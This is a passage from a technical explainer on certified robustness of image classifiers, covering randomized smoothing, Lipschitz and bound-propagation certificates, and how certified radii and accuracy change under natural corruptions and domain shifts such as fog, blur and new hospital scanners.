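| 32 pixels | 99% | 0.13 |
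| 8 pixels | 80% | 1.9 |
| 4 pixels | 33% | 6.5 |

All three patterns have the same contrast and undergo the same blur, but only the broadest stays within a radius of 0.5. A photograph of a clear sky might also stay in the ball when blurred, but one of grass would leave it.

### Distances of real corruptions

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) lists the average ℓ2 distance between the original CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C, for 15 corruptions at five severities. Some of the results:

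| Corruption | Mildest severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 5.40 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Elastic stretching | 7.37 | 4.76 |

Of the 75 averages, only the one for the mildest defocus blur is below the radius of 0.5. The next smallest is 1.06, so doubling the radius to 1.0 wouldn't include any others. Some individual images may be closer than the average. Elastic stretching moves images less as its severity increases, which again suggests that ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of how strongly an image has changed.

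These measurements are easy to confuse with earlier ones from *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020). In that paper, Wong and Kolter trained a generator to produce a corrupted version of an image from the original and a list of numbers called a latent code. They measured each corruption by the ℓ2 norm of its code. For the 12 corruptions other than noise, at the highest severity, a quarter of the codes had a norm below 2.7, half below 3.9 and three quarters below 10.2.

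A latent radius of 3.9 can't be compared with a certified pixel radius of 0.5, because it isn't a pixel distance. At the highest severity, motion blur moves an image slightly further in pixel space than elastic stretching does (4.97 against 4.76). But Wong and Kolter found that a latent radius of 5 included all the motion blur and left out elastic stretching, frost, fog, snow and glass blur.

### From a certified radius to an angle

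A norm-ball certificate does cover some rotations, and we can work out how many. Let $T_\theta x$ be the image $x$ after a transformation with parameter $\theta$, with $T_0x=x$. Suppose that the image never moves by more than $L$ per unit of the parameter:

$$\|T_\theta x-T_{\theta'}x\|\le L\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

Setting $\theta'=0$ shows that $T_\theta x$ is at most $L|\theta|$ away from $x$. If the certified radius is $R$, the prediction therefore can't change as long as $|\theta|\le R/L$. For the image with one edge of contrast 0.5, this gives the following ranges:

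| Change | ℓ2 distance per unit | Range for ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Range for ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.22 per grey level | 2.3 levels | 8 levels |
| Sideways shift | 4.9 per pixel | 0.10 pixels | 0.06 pixels |
| Rotation | 0.79 per degree | 0.63 degrees | 0.23 degrees |
| Enlargement (edge 8 pixels from the centre) | 0.42 per percentage point | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Three-pixel blur | 6.9 per unit of weight on each neighbour | weight 0.07 | weight 0.06 |

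In the last row, a weight of 1/3 on each neighbour would average the three pixels equally. With a weight of 0.07, each pixel keeps 86% of its own value, so the blur is very slight.

Photographs usually have many edges, which makes the ranges smaller. Nine separate edges like this one would triple $L$ for a sideways shift, since the squared changes add up, reducing the permitted shift to 0.03 pixels. Resolution has an even larger effect. At 224 × 224 pixels, the image with one edge can rotate by only 0.03 degrees before it may leave the ℓ2 ball. Real edges at that resolution are softer, which allows somewhat more rotation, but they would have to be very soft to allow 5 degrees.

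The rule also fails if $L$ isn't bounded. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* explains that for an image with perfectly sharp edges and no pixels, the distance shrinks only as the square root of the shift. A shift a hundred times smaller gives a distance only ten times smaller, so the distance per unit of shift has no upper limit. In a digital image, interpolation makes the distance proportional to the shift below one pixel, which keeps the ratio bounded.

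A wider range of angles needs more than one ball, so we could certify many rotated copies of the image, close enough together that every angle in between falls within the ball of some copy. *TSS* proves that this works for randomised smoothing if the gaps are smaller than the certified radius. To cover every angle from −5 to 5 degrees, the one-edge image needs at least 8 copies at 32 × 32 pixels and about 147 at 224 × 224, each with the same label and a radius of 0.5.

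### Outside the ball

As with the two-neuron network, an image that a natural shift moves outside the ball may still get the right label. Suppose a classifier labels an image "edge" if the average brightness of its right half exceeds that of its left half by more than 0.48. For our image the difference is 0.5, so the margin is 0.02. The difference changes by at most 0.036 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the certified radius is 0.02/0.036 ≈ 0.55.

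Brightening the image by 0.1 moves it ten times as far as that, an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, but the answer stays the same because both halves brighten equally. Moving the edge by one pixel is a slightly smaller change, with an ℓ2 distance of 4.9. It lowers the difference between the halves to 0.47 and flips the answer, so beyond the certified radius the direction of a change can matter more than its size.

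Real networks also classify many images outside the ball correctly. Wong and Kolter tested an ordinary network on the 12 non-noise corruptions at the highest severity, where the average pixel distances range from 2.4 to 13. It classified 67.0% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the unaltered ones.

Pixel distance doesn't reliably predict which corruptions will cause errors. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that fog lowers accuracy much more than brightness does, although the two change the pixels by similar amounts. The paper also measures LPIPS, a distance between a trained network's internal representations of two images. At the highest severity, the LPIPS distance is 0.33 for fog and 0.13 for brightness. LPIPS tracks the error rate better than ℓ2 distance does for every group of corruptions except noise.

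### Why a larger ball doesn't solve the problem

If the balls are too small, we could try to train classifiers with larger certified radii. This is hard, and there is a limit that better training can't remove. For example, the only sign of disease in a small X-ray might be a 4 × 4 pixel patch that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings. Erasing the patch moves the image by 3.5 in ℓ2, while shifting one long edge of the same contrast by a pixel moves it by 4.9. Any ball around the X-ray that is large enough to include the shift also includes the X-ray without the disease, so a classifier that is constant over the ball must be wrong about either the diseased X-ray or the healthy one.

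Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They used an automated search to alter 100 test digits within that radius so that each would resemble a different digit, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. As expected from the certificate, the network still gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-edited ones, because the people often saw a different digit.

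The certificate was mathematically correct, but the ball was too large for the task. The experiment shows what would happen if we enlarged certified radii enough to cover natural shifts. It doesn't show that certificates at the usual radii have the same flaw, because its radius of 0.4 is about thirteen times 8/255. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. An ℓ∞ ball must be slightly larger than that to include a uniform brightening by 0.1. For ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Brightening every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by about 12 grey levels moves it the same distance.

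Choosing a different norm wouldn't necessarily help. We would need a distance that always places an image closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would let us classify any new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Training with large radii can also do harm. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to be robust in a norm ball miss real changes of class more often than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers at a range of radii and found that the larger the radius, the less often the classifiers agreed with human labels on images whose class had changed. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem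 but didn't remove it.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict on ImageNet in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 images, and compared how far the corruptions moved the images with the distances between images of different classes. Any ℓ∞ radius small enough to exclude the images of other classes also excluded many of the corruptions. They propose instead measuring how far a change moves an image towards known examples of other classes, so that a strong blur can count as a small change and a swapped object as a large one.

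## What happens to certified accuracy when the test images are shifted?

A certificate for an unaltered photograph usually doesn't cover the foggy version, but we can compute a new one centred on the foggy image. The proof still holds because it doesn't require the image to come from the same source as the training data. The certified radius of a smoothed classifier depends only on how the base classifier labels noisy copies of the image, and fog can change those labels.

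Suppose a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ correctly labels 99% of the noisy copies of a chest X-ray "pneumonia", which gives a certified radius of 0.58. With a new scanner, that share might drop to 80% for the same patient. The answer is still right, but the radius is now 0.21. For another patient with pneumonia, the classifier might label 70% of the copies "healthy". That answer is wrong but has a valid certificate with a radius of 0.13.

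A shift can therefore lower the average certified radius (ACR) by making answers wrong or by shortening the radii of the right ones, as *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) points out. Because wrong answers count as zero, the two effects multiply:

$$\text{ACR}=\text{share of correct answers}\times\text{mean radius of the correct answers}$$

In an extreme example from the paper, a smoothed classifier had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training images, one group was mostly red and the other mostly green, and in the test images the colours were reversed. Accuracy was 21% and ACR 0.07, compared with 72% and 0.37 for a classifier trained and tested on digits without colour. Dividing ACR by accuracy gives a mean certified radius for correct answers of about 0.33 on coloured digits and 0.51 on plain ones. The radii were about a third shorter on coloured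 digits, but most of the drop in ACR came from wrong answers.

An accuracy of 21% on a two-class task is far worse than guessing, so the classifier must have relied heavily on colour. Such a classifier can vote almost unanimously for the wrong label, which gives the wrong prediction a large certified radius.

### Certified radii on corrupted images

Ordinary corruptions are less extreme than reversed colours. Sun, Mehra and colleagues recomputed certificates on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, the 2022 conference version of their preprint. They used all 15 corruptions at all five severities. The classifiers were trained with Gaussian noise but none of the other corruptions.

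Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies of it, so certification was limited to 500 images per corruption and severity on the CIFAR sets and 350 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, that is still 37,500 certificates per classifier, which would take six and a half days on one graphics card at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019.

The corruptions fall into three groups, based on whether they mostly change fine detail (high frequency) or broad areas of the image (low frequency). The high-frequency group contains the three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The middle group contains the four blurs and elastic stretching, and the low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) for classifiers with plain Gaussian training.

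| Dataset | Unaltered | All corruptions | High-frequency | Middle | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

On CIFAR-10, ACR falls by 21% over all corruptions and by 35% on the low-frequency ones. On ImageNet, it falls by 57% and 74%. The noise level $\sigma$ differs between the CIFAR sets and ImageNet, so these percentages are easier to compare than the radii themselves. (The paper also refers to ACR as "AUC".)

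The averages cover all five severities. At the highest severity alone, the loss on CIFAR-10 reaches 54%.

The appendix to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* lists each blur separately:

| Blur | CIFAR-10 ACR | Loss | ImageNet ACR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | | 0.600 | |
| Defocus | 0.380 | 18% | 0.174 | 71% |
| Frosted glass | 0.346 | 25% | 0.227 | 62% |
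| Motion | 0.338 | 27% | 0.212 | 65% |
| Zoom | 0.357 | 23% | 0.201 | 67% |

Of the four blurs, defocus lowers certified accuracy the least on CIFAR-10 and the most on ImageNet, so a ranking of blurs from one dataset may not hold on another.

The low-frequency corruptions differ even more from each other. On CIFAR-10, ACR is 0.187 for fog and 0.137 for contrast, but 0.439 for brightness, almost as high as on unaltered images. On ImageNet, ACR is 0.419 for brightness but only 0.013 for fog and 0.027 for contrast, so the classifier loses nearly all of its certified protection under fog and contrast. Reporting one figure for "weather" or "low-frequency corruption" hides this difference.

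Training methods that produce larger certified radii on unaltered images don't reduce the proportion of the radius lost on corrupted images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested MACER, which trains for a larger certified radius, and SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial examples to the training. On CIFAR-10, corruption lowered the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.539 to 0.426 with MACER and from 0.519 to 0.411 with SmoothAdv. Both lost 21%, the same as plain Gaussian training. Their radii on corrupted images were still larger than those of the plain classifier because their radii on unaltered images were larger.

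Certified accuracy also fell when the researchers used bound propagation instead of smoothing. They tested an 18-layer network because the bounds were useless for their usual 110-layer one. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 39.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 32.0% on corrupted ones and 24.9% on those with low-frequency corruptions. A smoothed network of the same design lost nearly the same proportion in each case, falling from 65.0% to 52.4% and 42.8%.

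### Why fog and contrast do the most damage

Sun, Mehra and colleagues trace the pattern to the Gaussian noise used in training. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, and the energy falls roughly with the square of the frequency. Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, so at ten times the frequency it is about a hundred times stronger relative to the picture.

Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ typically changes a single pixel value by about 64 of the 255 grey levels. Over a block of 16 × 16 pixels, most of these changes cancel out, so the average brightness of one colour changes by only about 4 levels. A network trained on images with this noise learns to ignore grain, but the noise rarely exposes it to the kind of gradual change across a large area that fog adds.

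To test whether frequency itself matters, without relying on particular corruptions, the researchers added a single wave with an ℓ2 size of 4 to CIFAR-10 images and recomputed the certified radii, repeating this for every frequency. With all three training methods, the average certified radius (ACR) was always below 0.3 for broad and medium waves, but it stayed high for the shortest waves. Because the waves were all the same size and nothing else in the images changed, this is good evidence that frequency itself matters.

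But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Uniform brightening is the lowest-frequency change possible, yet it lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's ACR by only 5%. On ImageNet, brightness does less damage than Gaussian noise (0.419 against 0.342), even though the classifier was trained on Gaussian noise. The bound propagation result also fits this explanation poorly, because that network didn't depend on Gaussian noise in training and still lost about a third of its ACR on low-frequency corruptions.

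Part of the reason may be that low contrast shortens certified radii however the classifier was trained. If a classifier only checks which half of an image is brighter, reducing the contrast to a fifth also reduces its certified radius to a fifth, even though its prediction stays the same. Brightening both halves equally changes neither the prediction nor the radius. This fits the figures for contrast and brightness, and fog also reduces contrast.

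Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the loss is a shortcoming of the certified classifiers, because networks designed to cope with corruptions still recognise images with low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, well. This shows that foggy images remain recognisable, but not that a better classifier could have radii as large around them as around clear images, since a fixed amount of pixel noise can hide more of a faint picture than of a clear one.

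### How much does FourierMix help?

If the training noise leaves broad changes uncovered, adding such changes to the training images should help. FourierMix, the method that Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose, does this as follows:

1. Split a training image into waves.
2. Multiply the height of each wave by a random factor. On CIFAR-10, the mildest setting allows changes of up to 20% and the strongest up to 60%.
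3. Move each wave sideways by a small random amount, at most an eighth of its length on CIFAR-10.
4. Turn the waves back into an image and mix it with randomly rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copies.

The factors are percentages, so the tall, broad waves change proportionally as much as the small, fine ones. A second component, hierarchical consistency regularisation (HCR), penalises the network during training if its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image or between differently altered versions of it.

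FourierMix with HCR raises ACR on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.363 to 0.460. Most of this gain has little to do with frequencies, since plain Gaussian noise with JSD, a simpler penalty for inconsistent outputs, already raises ACR to 0.439. JSD is named after the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several sets of predicted probabilities differ.

| Training | ACR, unaltered | ACR, all corruptions | Share kept | ACR, low-frequency |
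|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.363 | 79% | 0.301 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.535 | 0.439 | 82% | 0.346 |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.388 | 85% | 0.326 |
| FourierMix + JSD | 0.522 | 0.444 | 85% | 0.375 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 86% | 0.384 |

The fairest comparison is between Gaussian + JSD and FourierMix + HCR, which have the same ACR on unaltered images. On corrupted images, FourierMix + HCR has an ACR 0.021 higher, or about 5%. Almost all of the gain is on low-frequency corruptions, where the theory predicts it (0.038, compared with 0.001 on high-frequency ones). But the two methods also use different consistency penalties. When Gaussian and FourierMix both use JSD, FourierMix's ACR is only 0.005 higher over all corruptions and slightly lower on unaltered images.

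The improvement is smaller on ImageNet, where the problem is much worse. FourierMix + JSD reaches an ACR of 0.399 on corrupted images, compared with 0.395 for Gaussian + JSD. It does better on low-frequency corruptions (0.242 against 0.220) but worse on high-frequency ones. ACR under fog rises from 0.013 to 0.041, which is still only about 5% of the value on unaltered images. The gains are somewhat larger on a second set of corruptions, chosen to look different from the original 15. On that set, FourierMix + HCR beats Gaussian + JSD by 0.026 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on ImageNet.

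The researchers also tried adapting the CIFAR-10 classifier to the corrupted images at test time, without labels. One method updates the statistics the network uses to normalise its internal values, and the other also adjusts some weights to make predictions more confident. Both are popular for improving plain accuracy, but here they lowered ACR slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357.

### Easy images can inflate the average radius

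Nearly all of these results are average radii, so a few images with near-unanimous votes can change them a lot. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% lengthens its radius from 2.3σ to about 3σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues point out in their criticism of ACR that this adds about as much to the average as raising another image's vote share from 0% to 76%, which would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

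Their proof that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR relies on the same property. Consider a test set with two classes of equal size and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always outputs the same class, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its majority vote is always right. Their ACR depends on the number of noisy copies:

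| Noisy copies per image | ACR, always the same class | ACR, right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the useless classifier always has the larger radius. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius keeps growing with the number of copies, while the other classifier's radius can never exceed 1.28, the value for a vote share of exactly 90%.

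Sun, Mao and colleagues found that the training methods with the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 do worse than plain Gaussian training on hard images and better on easy ones. They then achieved the highest ACR yet on CIFAR-10 by modifying Gaussian training to discard hard images, show easy ones more often and push the classifier's votes on them closer to unanimity. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares instead of ACR.

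The criticism mainly affects comparisons between training methods. One of the methods they examined, consistency training, uses the same kind of penalty as JSD. The rise from 0.363 to 0.439 on corrupted images may therefore come partly from longer radii on easy images, possibly at the expense of hard ones. The same may be true of the 0.021 difference between Gaussian + JSD and FourierMix + HCR.

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids most of this problem, because an image counts once however large its radius is. At radius 0.25, FourierMix certifies 60.3% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and plain Gaussian training certifies 53.4%, so FourierMix does more than enlarge radii that were already large. But a comparison with plain Gaussian training doesn't separate the effect of FourierMix from that of the consistency penalty.

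The finding that corruption reduces certified robustness is more reliable, because it comes from testing the same classifier on altered and unaltered images. At radius 0.25, the classifier with plain Gaussian training has a certified accuracy of 65.4% on unaltered images, 53.4% on corrupted images and 44.6% on images with low-frequency corruptions. These are relative losses of 18% and 32%, close to the 21% and 35% losses in ACR.

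### Certificates in new domains and hospitals

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested certificates on collected images rather than corrupted versions of existing test images. They used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained a smoothed classifier on three of these domains and computed certificates on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. Besides ordinary pixel noise, they used a version of smoothing that rotates, shifts, scales or otherwise deforms copies of each image, so that the certified radius is a range of angles or sizes.

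Certified robustness carried over surprisingly well to the unseen domain, where ACR with pixel noise was only about 6% lower. The researchers attribute this to the network learning to tolerate noise in training and still tolerating it in the new domain. On images from that domain with added noise of $\sigma=0.25$, a network trained on noisy images was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained without noise.

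The 6% fall in average certified radius (ACR) is hard to reconcile with those accuracies. The network trained on noisy images correctly classified 91% of noisy images from the familiar domains, so its accuracy fell by 18% in the unseen domain. If wrong answers count as zero, ACR should fall by about as much, unless the remaining correct answers have larger radii. The paper describes its measure as the ACR "of correctly classified samples", which may mean that it leaves out wrong answers. In that case, the 6% fall shows only that the radii of correct answers hardly shrink.

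Alhamoud and colleagues tried to use FID (Fréchet inception distance) to predict how much robustness a classifier would lose on a new domain. FID compares two sets of images by the features that a trained network extracts from them, and a higher FID means that the sets are less alike. It did not predict the loss in robustness. Photographs had the highest FID from the other three domains, yet ACR was higher on unseen photographs than on images from the training domains.

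This may be because the classifiers used the standard architecture and training recipe for this benchmark, which start from a network already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the "unseen" photographs were probably familiar to the network, but FID measured only their distance from the paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four domains also give only four cases to compare, so the experiment can't rule out that some measure of similarity would work.

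A more realistic test used Camelyon17, a dataset of small microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The classifier decides whether an image contains a tumour. The researchers trained it on images from four hospitals and certified it on images from the fifth. With pixel noise, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS.

Plain accuracy showed little sign of this loss. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 97.5% in the familiar hospitals to 93.6% in the new one, and from 94.7% to 80.2% on PACS, yet the hospital dataset had the larger loss of certified robustness. This is possible because a vote can become much closer without changing the winner, as it did for the first patient with the new scanner. A hospital that checks only accuracy after buying a scanner could miss such a loss.

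Rotation was the exception, as certifying the tissue classifier against it gave almost the same curves for the familiar and new hospitals. The label depends on whether there is a tumour in the central 32 × 32 pixels of the image, and rotated tissue looks much like any other tissue, so rotation has little effect on the classifier in any hospital. This result probably doesn't carry over to chest X-rays, which have a top and a bottom.

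*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* aims to make certificates hold in unseen domains. By comparing several training domains, its classifier learns to use features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them, such as the shape of a digit rather than its colour. It then applies smoothing to those features. Because the network that extracts them has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius also holds for changes to the pixels. On coloured digits, photographs of faces and a dataset of objects in different visual styles, the method had a higher ACR in the unseen domain than four other smoothing methods.

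The paper also proves that two images from different domains get the same certified answer if the network extracts the same features from both. The theorem doesn't show that the network will extract the same features from a new hospital's images. If a scanner changes the features, the theorem no longer applies, and the new image needs its own certificate.

### The latest classifiers

The classifiers with the best certified accuracy today are newer than any of these experiments. Hu and colleagues report results for their Lipschitz network on the standard test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 for a classifier that uses random noise, also on unshifted images. The "covariate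 shift" in the title of the paper by Hedayatnia and colleagues refers to the denoiser's errors, not to images from a new camera or hospital. I found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 that recompute certificates on corrupted images for any of these three kinds of classifier.

Such a test would take little compute for Lipschitz networks, which need only one run per certificate, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Certifying every image in CIFAR-10-C would take 750,000 runs, whereas the smoothing experiment by Sun, Mehra and colleagues needed 3.75 billion runs for a twentieth of the images.

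## Does a larger certified radius go with better accuracy under natural shift?

A hospital choosing between two certified classifiers wants the one that classifies more images correctly after a change of scanner. It may face no attackers but still hope that the classifier with the larger certified radius will be the more accurate one.

A larger certified radius goes with better accuracy by definition under one natural shift, Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a cheap camera sensor. At a given noise level, the certified radius of a smoothed classifier depends only on how many noisy copies of an image the base classifier labels correctly. The radius therefore measures the base classifier's accuracy under that noise, as Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) point out in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*.

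Ford and colleagues also linked distance from the decision boundary to error under noise, for ordinary networks, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If a flat decision boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image, a share $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ of its noisy copies falls on the wrong side. With $\sigma=0.25$, that is 16% for a boundary at distance 0.25 and 2.3% for one at 0.5. Blur, fog and rotation have no such formula, so we need experiments to test whether the link extends to them.

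### Separating robustness from accuracy

The main difficulty is that classifiers that do well on ordinary images usually also do well on shifted ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ImageNet networks trained without any norm-ball defence. As their accuracy on unaltered images rises from 71.4% to 84.0%, their mean corruption error falls at every step, from 86.2 to 53.6. If the more accurate networks also happened to have larger certified radii, the radius would seem to predict accuracy under corruption even if it had no effect.

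Corruption accuracy can also change a lot while norm-ball robustness stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers narrowed one layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, leaving it less room to represent the images. Accuracy on corrupted images fell along with accuracy on clean ones, from 77.2% to 50.2%. Robustness to attacks was low at every width.

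A fair test therefore needs many classifiers and must hold clean accuracy constant. It should report each shift separately, because an average can hide a gain on blur and a loss on fog. It should also include several severities, since *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift gets slightly stronger.

Taori and colleagues control for clean accuracy with a measure called *effective robustness*. They first plot the accuracy of ordinary models on the standard test set against their accuracy on the shifted one, and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. (The curve is a straight line after each accuracy $a$ is converted to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$.) The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

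$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 68% on the shifted images, and those with 70% get 56%. A researcher retrains one of the 80% models to resist attacks, and its accuracy falls to 70% on the standard images and 60% on the shifted ones. Its effective robustness is +4 points, because ordinary models with the same standard accuracy get only 56% on the shifted images. But the original model got 68%, so retraining lowered accuracy on those images by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change, here −8, *relative robustness*, and argue that a useful method should make both measures positive.

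### Seven smoothed classifiers

Jeong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on certified classifiers. They compared seven ways of training a smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, all with $\sigma=0.25$, and measured accuracy on each of the 15 standard corruptions, counting abstentions as wrong. The table gives some of their results, with the four blurs averaged.

| Training | ACR, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | All corruptions | Blurs | Fog | Contrast |
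|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.420 | 73.0% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 76.6% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 52.4% | 39.4% |
| MACER | 0.531 | 79.5% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 45.4% | 34.8% |
| Consistency | 0.552 | 75.8% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 51.4% | 37.8% |

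CAT-RS, the paper's own training method, checks how many of four noisy copies of an image the network gets right. If the network gets all four right, CAT-RS searches for harder noise to train on. If it gets some wrong, CAT-RS trains only on the easier copies, so that the network doesn't lose accuracy on other images by trying to fit one that is too hard.

The Gaussian and CAT-RS classifiers are useful to compare because their accuracy on unaltered images is almost the same. CAT-RS has a 33% higher ACR, and its accuracy is 5.7 points higher on corrupted images overall and about 8 points higher on blur. It is slightly less accurate than the Gaussian classifier on fog and contrast.

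A rank correlation across all seven classifiers measures whether a larger certified radius goes with better accuracy under natural shift. It is 1 if the classifiers are in the same order on both measures, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The last column gives the partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy.

| Accuracy on | Correlation with ACR | Correlation with clean accuracy | Correlation with ACR, clean accuracy held constant |
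|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (three kinds) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Blur (four kinds) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.18 |
| Contrast | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.18 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

For noise and blur, a larger average certified radius (ACR) goes with better accuracy, even among classifiers with similar clean accuracy. For fog and contrast, ACR barely predicts accuracy, but clean accuracy predicts it well. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found that certified radii shrink most under these same corruptions.

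However, there are only seven classifiers, and two random rankings of seven items have a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, positive or negative, almost one time in ten. Jeong and colleagues also used only 100 images for each corruption and severity, so the accuracy for a single corruption has a margin of error of about four percentage points. CAT-RS scored slightly higher with Gaussian noise (76.8%) than on the full set of unaltered images (76.3%), probably because of the small sample. The classifiers' order on fog could easily change with more images.

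A larger certified radius doesn't guarantee better overall accuracy on corrupted images. SmoothAdv's average certified radius (ACR) is 28% higher than that of plain Gaussian training, but its accuracy on corrupted images is 0.7 points lower. It is about two points more accurate on blur but seven points less accurate on fog.

All seven classifiers use the same noise level, but developers can also enlarge the radius by adding more noise, which very likely lowers accuracy under natural shift. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 increases the ACR of CAT-RS from 0.562 to 0.815 but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.3% to 43.2%. With $\sigma=0.25$, it classifies 70.1% of corrupted images correctly. To match that with $\sigma=1.0$, it would have to be far more accurate on corrupted images than on unaltered ones.

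### Networks certified by bound propagation

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) ran a similar comparison for networks trained to be easy to certify with bound propagation. It used six certified training methods and two kinds of adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it. The networks were tested on corrupted MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images that none of them had seen in training.

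The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking under corruption. On the digits, training for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 also made little difference in most cases.

The weak correlation on digits is limited evidence because the six methods' certified accuracies at radius 0.3 all lie between 93.6% and 94.0%. Retraining a method from a different random start typically changes its certified accuracy by 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points, so the order of the six is partly due to chance. The CIFAR-10 networks provide a better test because their certified accuracies at radius 2/255 vary more widely, from 56% to 64%. Mao and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as consistent with those on digits.

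The results for individual corruptions are closer to those for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, networks with certified or adversarial training were more robust than those with standard training to noise, blur and pixelation, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues explain that both methods protect a small neighbourhood around each image, and global changes such as these move the image outside it. On digits, certified training improved robustness to most corruptions, but not to changes in brightness.

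Their measure makes certified networks look better than they would be in use. They divide accuracy on corrupted digits by accuracy on clean ones, so a network can score well even if its accuracy is low on both. This matters little on MNIST, where every network gets about 99% right. On CIFAR-10, the standard network gets 91.3% of clean images right, and the most accurate network certified at radius 8/255 gets 54.3%. Even if corruption didn't reduce the certified network's accuracy at all, the standard network would match it by keeping 60% of its own accuracy.

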